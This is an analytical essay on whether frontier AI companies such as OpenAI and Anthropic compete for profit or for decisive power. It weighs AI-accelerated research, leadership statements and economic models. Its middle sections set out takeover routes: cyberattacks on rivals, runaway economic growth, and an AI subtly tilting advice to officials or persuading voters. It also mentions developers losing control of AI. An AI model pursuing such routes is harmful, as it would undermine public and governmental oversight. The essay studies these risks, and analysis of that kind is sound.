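# Expected Decisive Advantage and Whether AI Companies Compete for Power or for Profit

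## The argument and the terms it uses

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that sell access to large AI models, which customers use for programming, answering questions and office work. They compete for these customers as two airlines would. Several leaders of AI companies have also said that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could gain overwhelming economic or strategic power. Anyone who believes this has more to fear from a rival than lost sales. If each company thinks the other's victory would be worse than losing a market, are they still firms competing for profit, or have they become rivals for power, somewhat like two hostile states?

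Some of what the companies' leaders say about each other fits the supposition. In February 2026 Anthropic released four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl, that mocked advertisements in chatbot conversations, which OpenAI had just begun to test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic "authoritarian", and his marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). PC Gamer also quoted Altman's charge that Anthropic "wants to control what people do with AI". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has privately likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried.

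Hostile words between the two men are weak evidence of anything larger, so the larger claim needs a proper argument. It is easy to call a competitor a tyrant in a quarrel over advertising, and Anthropic had already been selling itself as the trustworthy alternative. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's San Francisco billboards in May 2025 read "AI that you can trust". Amodei also worked at OpenAI until late 2020, and the Wall Street Journal traces part of the hostility to old fights there over power and credit.

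### AGI, superintelligence and the companies building them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary a little. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the most competent humans as the standard and note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI, quoted in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

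Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or organisation at nearly all cognitive work. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. People tend to discuss AGI and superintelligence together because AGI could do AI research itself, and so might soon lead to superintelligence.

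A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, released ChatGPT in 2022 and is still privately held. Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early backer, later started a rival called xAI. New companies are still entering the field. Amazon released its first open model in the first week of December 2026.

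### Losing a market and losing a contest over power

In ordinary market competition, the loser sells less but usually survives and can catch up. Frontier AI developers have so far competed this way. In 2025 OpenAI took in roughly three times as much revenue as Anthropic, according to Goldman's *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026). Anthropic's sales then passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). The usual measure is the run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts Anthropic's at $9 billion for the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to the company's own securities filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue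 as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

OpenAI, meanwhile, ended November at about $50 billion, roughly where it had been two months earlier and some 20% below its own expectations. That is an unpleasant autumn for a company, but nothing worse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a source who puts $130 billion on its balance sheet, and OpenAI still plans to go public in 2027. (Run rates are informal, and companies calculate them differently, so the exact gap deserves less trust than the change of places.)

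Losing a contest over power differs from losing one over profit because the winner can decide what the others may build, what they may own, and whether they carry on at all. *Governance of superintelligence* is about restraining such power. A post called *AI centralization and the One Ring* describes what might happen without that restraint, comparing a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novel that could bring the rest of the world under its maker's control. The post is deliberately one-sided, but it shows what a person might fear. *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the same worry by discussing Amodei's description of AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". A country has a ruler, and the essay asks whether that would be the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself.

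Monopoly falls on the market side of this line. A company that took every customer from its rivals would be very rich, and the rivals might go bankrupt, but their owners would keep their houses, their votes and their right to sue. The return from a monopoly is financial, so a company that races to get one has a profit motive, however ruthless it is.

States have long faced contests of the harsher kind. Scholars call it a security dilemma when one party's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Suppose two states each deter attack by being able to strike back with nuclear missiles, and one starts building a shield that could stop any incoming missile. Even if it wants only safety, its rival stands to lose the ability to strike back, and so has reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire before the shield is ready. Rendall and colleagues report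 that some analysts expect advanced AI to make such a shield possible.

### The premises and what would make them false

The argument that AI companies are in a contest over power has four premises.

1. Company leaders expect the first to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage: a lead so large that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting its way.
2. Whoever expects this has reason to want control over AGI, or to deny that control to rivals, beyond any profit.
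3. This reason governs what the companies do, despite their investors and customers.
4. Companies so moved threaten one another much as rival states do.

Conclusion: the competition between these companies is a contest over power.

Premise 1 is about what people expect, and the simplest way it could be false is that the leaders don't mean what they say. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the big American AI companies are afraid of their competition, and that talk of dangerous superintelligence may win them relief from competing with one another and protection from China. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also asks what the companies stand to gain from their warnings. The suspicion is reasonable, but it bears more directly on the danger they describe than on the decisive advantage they expect, because an executive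 could exaggerate the danger and still sincerely believe in the advantage.

The leaders could also be sincere about how much AI will matter and still expect several companies to reach AGI within months of one another, with none decisively ahead. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI gives some support to that expectation. If AGI has already arrived, as a few people hold, then reaching it has not put anyone in charge. A believer in premise 1 would then have to place the decisive advantage a little later, between AGI and superintelligence.

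Premise 2 is open to doubt because a company could expect a decisive advantage and want it badly, but only for the money. Keep the Future Human bases the commercial case for AGI on its potential to replace workers one for one. Wages make up a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so even a fraction of them would come to trillions of dollars a year. The essay nevertheless rejects the view that the companies want only money, and holds that they are really after the power to decide who gets access to AGI and how they use it. But it infers this motive from the companies' situation, and concedes that they seldom say such things aloud.

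Altman has come close to saying that his industry competes for power. In April 2026 he blamed the drama between AI companies on a "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported. He added that OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power. Even if he is right about the others and honest about himself, premise 2 still holds for him, because it covers a denial motive as well as a power motive. The power motive is the wish to hold control over AGI or its effects beyond what that control earns. The denial motive is the wish to keep a rival from holding that control, whether or not one wants it oneself. OpenAI's *Our principles* is compatible with the denial motive. It presents a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way.

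The denial motive also applies to a rival that has no wish to be a tyrant but might carelessly lose control of its AI or deliberately hand control over to it. Some competitors have come to suspect that Anthropic would do the latter. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejecting any "'handover' of society to AI", and Altman insisting that people should keep "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic, and an Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often argued for human control. Fair or not, the suspicion is about control rather than lost sales. Premise 2 would fail for a leader who expected any winner to behave well, or who expected a government to take charge of whatever the first company built.

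Premise 3 depends on the word "governs". Most of what a frontier developer does, such as training a better model or renting more computers, would serve profit and power equally well, so an observer can't tell from it which motive governs. The premise is true only if the desire for control prevails when the two motives call for different actions, and false if the companies' leaders hold grand beliefs but do what their funders require.

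Those people have a good deal of leverage. Anthropic has taken on $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. OpenAI projects that it will burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Amodei's own career shows the pull of commercial pressure. As he was leaving OpenAI, he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies and "public-good" companies and gave the ideal mix as 75% public good. Within five years, he and his co-founders were lining up banks for a share sale. But a company that wanted power would need all that revenue too, since computers cost the same whatever their purpose, so going public is consistent with seeking either power or profit.

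The phrase "much as rival states do" makes premise 4 a strong claim. States threaten one another because no higher authority governs them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to courts, regulators and police. If the law can protect a company from a rival that has won, or if the two companies can bind each other by contract, both the premise and the comparison with states fail. The companies have also cooperated in ways one would not expect of enemies. Goldman notes that they have at times run safety evaluations of each other's models before release. Rendall and colleagues do extend the worry beyond governments, writing that the possibility of "a state or non-state actor" taking over the world risks an intense security dilemma. But their case is about the United States and China, and extending it to two companies in one country needs a separate argument.

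The premises do not require anyone to be power-hungry. If every company had only the denial motive, each would race to stop the others and would see them racing too, so they would end up in a contest over power that none had wanted. If premise 4 were false, that would not make the companies ordinary firms, because they might still want control more than money but be unable to do one another much harm.

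### Why belief is enough, and why the answer matters

The four premises don't include the claim that the first company to reach AGI *will* gain a decisive advantage, because people act on what they expect. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to disarm a nuclear state. He may be right, but Rendall and colleagues observe that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to use its weapons. Similarly, a company's leaders may think the idea of a decisive advantage is nonsense and still have to reckon with a rival that believes in it and spends accordingly.

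Whether the belief is true does affect how long it can last. If leads keep disappearing, as OpenAI's did, sensible people should expect the next one to disappear too. But believers can dismiss this evidence unusually easily, because they can always reply that nobody has crossed the threshold yet.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to change what the companies do, because a tax, a fine or a subsidy works on profit. Imagine that training a risky new model would bring a company $5 billion in profit, counting the customers it would otherwise lose, and that the government sets a fine of $10 billion. A profit-seeker stops. Now imagine that the company's leaders also think the model would cut the chance of a rival's final victory by two percentage points, and that they would pay a trillion dollars to prevent that victory. Two per cent of a trillion is $20 billion. Training is now worth $25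 billion to them, so they pay the fine and carry on. (The figures are invented, and a fine large enough to empty the company's accounts would stop it whatever its motive, since it could no longer buy computers.)

The fearful company might stop if it were assured that its rival had stopped too, because the $20 billion would then no longer enter its calculation. In September 2026 the industry was asking for something similar. Amodei called for a slowdown whose limits depended on the whole industry taking part, as Umoh (2026) describes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, and Altman suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action. This does little to settle whether the companies compete for power or for profit, because a firm afraid of subjection and a firm afraid of losing customers would both prefer a truce to stopping alone. A truce would also suit the companies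 Doctorow describes, which are tired of competing.

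## What a decisive advantage is and how a company could gain one

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), under which a project has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply the idea to any actor that controls powerful enough AI, including companies.

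Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as an ability, so a company could have one without using it. But the company would have to be able to defeat the United States and China as well as its competitors. Premise 1 requires a weaker advantage, one that leaves competitors with no hope of recovery even if the company still has to obey the law.

### A scale of advantages

Four advantages are lesser than the one Bostrom defined: a product lead, a monopoly, a dominant share of the whole economy, and leverage over a government. A company can have any of these without having the next one.

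Anthropic has outsold OpenAI since the second quarter of 2026, which suggests something like a product lead. It does not have a monopoly, since OpenAI still sells about $50 billion a year. If Anthropic took over all of those sales and every other AI company closed, it would have a monopoly and revenue of about $131 billion a year, or 0.13% of a world economy of about $100 trillion.

A dominant share of an economy doesn't guarantee leverage over its government either. In the early 1970s Aramco, which belonged to four American oil companies, produced nearly all the oil on which Saudi Arabia's economy depended. The Saudi government still bought them out, and owned the whole company by 1980. A company can also have leverage without domination. Several American banks had a lot of leverage in 2008, when the government rescued them because their collapse would have hurt everyone, but they had no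 authority over its soldiers.

The scale ranks advantages by how much the holder could do, and a company could reach a higher level without passing through the lower ones. A fifty-person firm with an unstoppable way into government networks would have leverage over a government despite having almost no share of the economy. A company could also gain a decisive advantage over other companies before reaching the top of the scale. If it produced half the world's output, it could outbid every competitor for chips and staff indefinitely, even if a parliament could still break it up.

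### Four routes for a company

The most discussed route is recursive self-improvement, in which a company's models take over more and more of its research, so each generation arrives sooner and is better at producing the next. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. Rendall and colleagues describe similar loops that could occur in the design of AI chips and in the capacity to manufacture them. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

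On its own, though, this route only gives the company better AI. The company still has to use that AI to gain power over others, and the other three routes are ways of doing that.

One is to outgrow everyone else. A company with better AI earns more, buys more computers with the money and trains better AI still. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic alone had been growing about tenfold a year. Nobody should extrapolate that very far, because at the same rate its sales would exceed the entire world economy in a little over three years. But growth could slow a great deal and still be enough. Suppose a company accounted for 1% of world output and doubled its output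 every year while everyone else grew at 3%. After seven years it would be producing more than the rest of the world combined. (It would need AI that could do most jobs, including physical ones, and somewhere to put the factories.)

The cyber and military route is quicker if it works. A company can attack through software without an army, and a cyberattack costs almost nothing to copy. AI that found security flaws faster than anyone could repair them might let its owner read a competitor's research or shut down its data centres. Dominating states is much harder. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a decisive military advantage requires a leap in capability that comes too fast for others to keep pace and overcomes nuclear deterrence. Fearon has doubts about overcoming deterrence. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence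 Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that nobody could rehearse a strike on a nuclear arsenal under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off the network.

A company might instead steer a government from within, without fighting it. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI strong enough to give a state dominance abroad would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. If ministers, generals and their staffs all relied on one company's AI to draft laws, assess threats and judge the company's own safety tests, the company could tilt the advice a little each time, and officials would have no equally capable adviser to check it against. The company could also try to sway voters, since a persuasive AI that talks to millions of people every day can influence them more than an advertisement can. This route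 works only if no other company has comparable AI, because officials could otherwise check the advice against a rival's.

### How a three-month lead could become three years

Each of these routes is easier with a long lead, and recursive self-improvement is supposed to turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leader's models become good enough to make its research go twelve times as fast. The follower, still working at the old pace, reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader is 12 × 3 = 36 months ahead, measured at the old pace.

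How far the gap widens depends on how the follower gets its own speed-up. If it has to build equally good models first, it will then also go twelve times as fast, and the gap will stop widening at three years of progress. By the calendar, the follower will still be only three months behind, so the leader's three years are worth having only if it can do something irreversible within three months. If the follower speeds up at the same moment as the leader, perhaps because both can buy the same research tools, the gap stays at three months of progress, which the follower can now cover in about a week.

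Theft would shorten the lead more abruptly. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A follower that stole them once a month would never be more than a month behind, which in this example is one year of progress. The stolen model would also give the follower the twelvefold speed-up.

It is unclear whether twelvefold is realistic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR reports that Anthropic's staff informally say their internal models give them an uplift of about that size. But that figure is for the researchers' labour, and Cotra explains why the company's overall progress would speed up far less.

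Better software and more computing power both improve AI models. If each had been supplying half of the progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software research needs both researchers and experiments, and experiments need computers. In a simple model that gives researchers and experiments equal weight, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that AI must multiply labour by about ten to double the rate of progress, which is close to what Anthropic's staff report.

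Thomas Kwa, also of METR, makes a related point about programming. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be sped up, then even instant coding would let the researcher finish at most twice as much work.

The best measurement of the actual speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR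 would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. But the published estimate is enough to recalculate the lead. At double speed, a three-month lead becomes six months of progress, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times normal speed gives roughly four to nine months. A lead of that size is commercially useful but far short of three years.

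The estimate may rise above two, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But a company's lead also depends on how fast its rival moves, and METR measured only one company. There is some evidence that everyone has accelerated, since several companies make models trained to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that these models improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth.

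Copying already keeps public leads short, and the best models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only months. Competition from these downloadable models also holds prices down, as Todd notes, which leaves a leader less money to reinvest.

### Why a lead might not become decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any one step in AI progress will be decisive. If AI capability is divided into levels, they suggest, a level 30 system might dominate a level 15 system but not a level 29 one. A company would then need to be many levels ahead, and they think followers have several ways of preventing that. Followers could use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, or theft. AI companies generally rank at two or three on a common security scale of one to five, where five means able to withstand the best-resourced states. States that feared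 subjection might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

Part of the reply is that these defences are available mostly to states. If a Chinese intelligence agency stole Anthropic's weights, OpenAI would not benefit, and an American competitor that stole them would risk prosecution. Companies can distil a competitor's model, but only if they can query it, and a leader can keep its best model to itself. Anthropic has stronger models than the ones it sells. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the index includes recent internal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of their considerations is conclusive and that AI might help companies secure their weights.

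They also respond to the objection that an intelligence explosion would carry the leader through many levels before others could react. The faster AI improves, they argue, the more likely its makers are to lose control of it, and a company that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. This is a good reason to expect fewer winners, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about competitors, because a rival about to lose control of a superintelligence is at least as frightening as one about to win.

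Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe raise a different doubt, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and software alone can't produce them. Armies and factories did adopt electricity slowly, but partly because people had to work out how to reorganise around it, and AGI could do much of that work itself. It would still have to wait for mines, machine tools and concrete, so the objection is stronger against a military route than against a cyberattack.

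Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary economic lead becomes a durable one. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Two of these matter most here: the gap in the quality of their AI, *x*, and the gap in how widely they use it, *z*. If chips are plentiful, and leaving out constant terms, the gaps change like this:

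- yearly change in *x* = *bz* − *ax*
- yearly change in *z* = *cx* − *dz*

The terms with minus signs are the forces that close a gap, such as imitation. The other two are feedback, since wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI, and better AI gives people more reason to use it. Suppose both gaps start at 1, each would shrink by 20% a year if left alone, and each adds 30% of its size to the other. Each then loses 0.2 and gains 0.3, so the lead grows by a tenth every year. If the feedback is only 10%, each gap loses 0.2 and gains 0.1, and the lead fades. In general, the lead runs away when *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. (The percentages are invented.)

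A lead can become permanent if the feedback that widens it is stronger than the imitation that steadily erodes it. An intelligence explosion would be enough to produce such a lead, but it isn't necessary in the model, because reinvested earnings can do the same. Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the results ranged from the follower catching up to extreme dominance.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ from national economies in ways that limit the comparison. They hire from the same pool of researchers and buy from many of the same suppliers, so ideas probably pass between them faster than between the United States and China. Investors can also fund a follower long before it makes a profit, which is how Anthropic came to overtake OpenAI. But investors can abandon a follower too, and OpenAI's difficulty in completing its latest funding round is what one would expect if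 investors had begun to favour the leader. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. A permanent lead may still be possible without the first assumption. The second excludes one of the main reasons for thinking that a race might have no winner.

### What a reasonable person could believe

A reasonable person could think it very unlikely that any company will gain the power to dominate the world, and rather more likely that one will put its competitors permanently behind. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that research accelerates enough to open a lead of several years. If it does, they give a 25% chance that the leader keeps that lead long enough to use it, then a 60% chance that it also keeps control of its AI, and finally a 30% chance that no government stops it. The chance that all four happen is about 2%. Without the last condition,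 which matters less for an advantage over other companies alone, it is 6%. The result is sensitive to these guesses. Raising each of the four by half gives 9%, and nothing in the evidence so far shows that the higher guesses would be unreasonable.

Whether the chance of a rival's final victory is 2% or 9% could change what a company does. The invented company described earlier faced a $10 billion fine for training a risky model worth $5 billion in profit, and its leaders would pay a trillion dollars to prevent a rival's final victory. Suppose the model would also cut the chance of that victory by a tenth. If the chance is 2%, that reduction is worth $2 billion to them, which brings the model's total value to $7 billion, and they obey the law. If the chance is 9%, the model is worth $14 billion, so they train it and pay the fine. Leaders who regarded a rival's victory as the end of everything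 they cared about would pay well over a trillion dollars to prevent it, and they would then train the model even if the chance were 2%.

A company that waited until it was sure its rival's lead was decisive would probably act too late. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that acts while the gap is small does much better than one that acts later, and little can stop an intelligence explosion once it is established.

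## What company leaders have said about being first

For more than ten years, leaders of AI companies have talked to investors, employees, journalists and each other about who will be first. Their statements are an obvious way to check Premise 1, that they expect whoever is first to gain a decisive advantage, but what they say varies a good deal with the audience. For each statement, it helps to ask who would gain (the company, its country or everyone), whether they would gain money or control, and what the speaker stood to get by saying it. A chief executive who needs a billion dollars, for example, has reason to describe a large prize whether or not he believes in it.

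### What OpenAI thought it might win

In an interview in May 2019, Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". (In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach.) He added that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that. The remark appears in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from lawyers, economists, former OpenAI employees and others who opposed the company's plans to restructure. The letter gives the date as 2020, but its footnote cites a recording posted on 18 May 2019.

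The winner in this remark is plainly the company. Its gain is nominally money, but at that size the difference between money and power matters little, since whoever owned everything worth having could decide what everyone else did. A month earlier, Greg Brockman, then as now one of OpenAI's leaders, had made the more modest claim that whoever built AGI could create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". The most valuable companies of 2019 were worth about $1 trillion, so two orders of magnitude more, or a hundred times as much, would be about $100 trillion, which is more than the whole world produced that year. In the same interview, Brockman said that OpenAI's goal was for AGI to go well for the world, not to be the one that built it.

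Both men had a commercial interest in what they said. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by its nonprofit, so it could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. By October, Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and Altman was telling a conference that OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, as Vanian reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019).

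OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is some evidence that its leaders meant what they said. The cap allowed someone who invested $10 million to take out $1 billion, and a limit that high matters only if returns might exceed it. But leaders who didn't expect such returns could also have had reason to set the cap, because it would have no effect if returns never reached it and could still encourage investors to think about a hundredfold return.

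In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2020) took OpenAI to be sincere about AGI. He argued that if people there believed AGI was plausible in the near term, they would need a lot of money for hardware and talent to keep some influence over the field's direction. He also thought that a company founded to ensure that AGI helps humanity would mostly attract people who took AGI seriously. His argument shows that the fundraising is consistent with a sincere belief, but it would also be consistent with a company professing that belief because it appeals to investors.

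In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. It explained that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies" (quoted in the forum thread *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*). By its own account, then, OpenAI had once thought that a single project might dominate, but no longer did. The change of mind was convenient because investors prefer uncapped returns, and it helped OpenAI raise money in 2025, as the prospect of dominance had in 2019.

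### Has anyone become uncatchable?

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained company documents showing that Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, according to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*. People who discuss the pitch online usually quote it as predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. This is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed, because the quote is second-hand and comes from private documents meant to attract investors. But the forecast gives specific years, so it is worth checking regardless of who made it.

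The forecast refers to companies in the plural. It could mean that a single leader would pull away from everyone, or that the few companies already at the front would keep pace with each other while newcomers, such as the French company Mistral, dropped out of contention. The second outcome would be comfortable for the leading companies, and investors would pay well for a stake in one, but it would not put any one company in charge of the others.

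If the forecast meant a single leader, it has failed so far, because Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. It hasn't done much better as a forecast about a small group of leaders. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance by the summer of 2026, and anyone could download it. Its maker, Moonshot, started only in 2023, the year of the pitch.

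The forecast was about the generations of models that come after 2026, so its real test is still to come. But new competitors have kept entering the field, contrary to what someone who invested in 2023 would have expected if they thought entry would soon be impossible.

### A country's lead and a company's lead

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he posted on his website in June 2026, Amodei considered a nation with powerful AI facing another that was three years behind. He wrote that it could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He imagined a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and other tasks.

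The gain in this case is control, by force if necessary, and it goes to a nation. Amodei was addressing policymakers, and he wanted several things from them. One was tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. That doesn't make him wrong about the swordsmen. (Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, argued in July that open models strengthen American developers and defenders. More developers would mean more customers for Nvidia.)

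An argument about "the nation that leads" easily becomes one about "the company that leads", because the AI geniuses would run in a company's data centre and America could win only if an American company did. This shift helps companies raise money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the warning about China catching up makes a funding round feel patriotic.

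But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose one American company is 36 months ahead of the best foreign developer and another is 35 months ahead. The United States then leads by three years, but its leading company leads by only one month. In Amodei's comparison, America would be the Marines facing swordsmen, while the leading company would be facing other Marines with slightly older rifles. The case for keeping America ahead of China is therefore a reason to have good American AI companies, but not a reason for Anthropic or OpenAI in particular to be in front.

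Even a company three years ahead of everyone else would lack most of what makes Amodei's comparison frightening. The geniuses in his comparison work for a nation, which already has troops and the legal authority to use them. A company would have to get both from a government.

The inference is stronger if a country depends on a single company for all its best AI, because officials then have no rival to turn to. Amodei evidently sees this danger, since in the same essay he points out that companies have captured states before, citing the East India Company. He also says that neither companies nor governments can safely have sole control of AI this capable.

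Amodei was describing a gap that might open up. No country still in the race is known to be three years behind the leader, and Kimi K3 shows that China is closer than that. A gap between two American companies would be easier to close because they hire from the same pool of staff.

### Warnings against too much power

For the past year Altman has mostly warned the public against concentrated power. In his April 2026 statement of principles for OpenAI, he said that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI on their own, and that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they did not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra much the same thing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman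 voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

These statements partly support premise 1. A leader who warns the world about a handful of companies controlling superintelligence either thinks they could control it or wants others to think so. The gain he describes is also control, not just money. But Altman says "a handful", which means an advantage for the leading companies over everybody else, while premise 1 requires an advantage for the first company over the others. If five companies shared the power, the public would have good reason to worry, but OpenAI might have little to fear from Anthropic.

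The warnings are much weaker evidence of what Altman himself wants, because a company seeking control would publish the same words. They also commit OpenAI to very little. The last of its principles is adaptability, where Altman says he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give people less freedom in exchange for more safety. He does promise that the company will explain when and why its principles change, and outsiders can at least hold it to that.

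Critics have focused on Altman's conduct. After he invited examples of how the "Ring of Power" might have corrupted him, the post *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety* listed eight. A reader complained that the list left out the worst one, the agreements allowing OpenAI to take back equity from staff who criticised it. That example is about an employer's power over employees, and employers with no interest in AGI have done similar things.

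In a plan published in June, Altman and Pachocki say they expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Building such AI is the first of OpenAI's three goals, and they think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside people by March 2028. OpenAI is therefore trying to bring about recursive self-improvement, the most likely way for one company to turn a short lead into a long one. Altman and Pachocki justify this on grounds of safety rather than winning, saying that making AI safe is a hard research problem and that they don't think people can solve it fast enough without AI's help.

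They may be right about that. But from Anthropic's position, a rival is saying that it opposes concentrated power and also that it is building the technology most likely to concentrate it. Anthropic would be unwise to rely on the first statement and ignore the second. Altman and Pachocki more or less admit this difficulty. They write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and they want an international organisation that could slow everyone down together.

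In October 2025, Altman also said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that he did not expect "a winner-take-all market or even close to it", and that he would bet against one even for consumer products. He compared AI to the transistor, which went into every kind of device without anyone ending up owning it. The interviewer had just suggested that OpenAI, with about a trillion dollars of deals, might itself be the bubble.

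This denial deserves a little more credit than the warnings, because it went against one of Altman's interests. The partners paying for OpenAI's computers would presumably have liked to hear that the company would take the whole market. Competition regulators would not, so he also had something to gain from the denial. But he was talking about sales of AI products. Someone could expect ten companies to sell chatbots profitably until one of them builds a superintelligence, and Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI was trying to build one.

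Amodei's warnings are more awkward for him because they apply to his own company. In January 2026, he named AI companies as a risk in *The Adolescence of Technology*, along with governments and other more obvious actors. He stood to gain some trust by saying so, since Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. In June, he cited its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example of the checks AI companies need.

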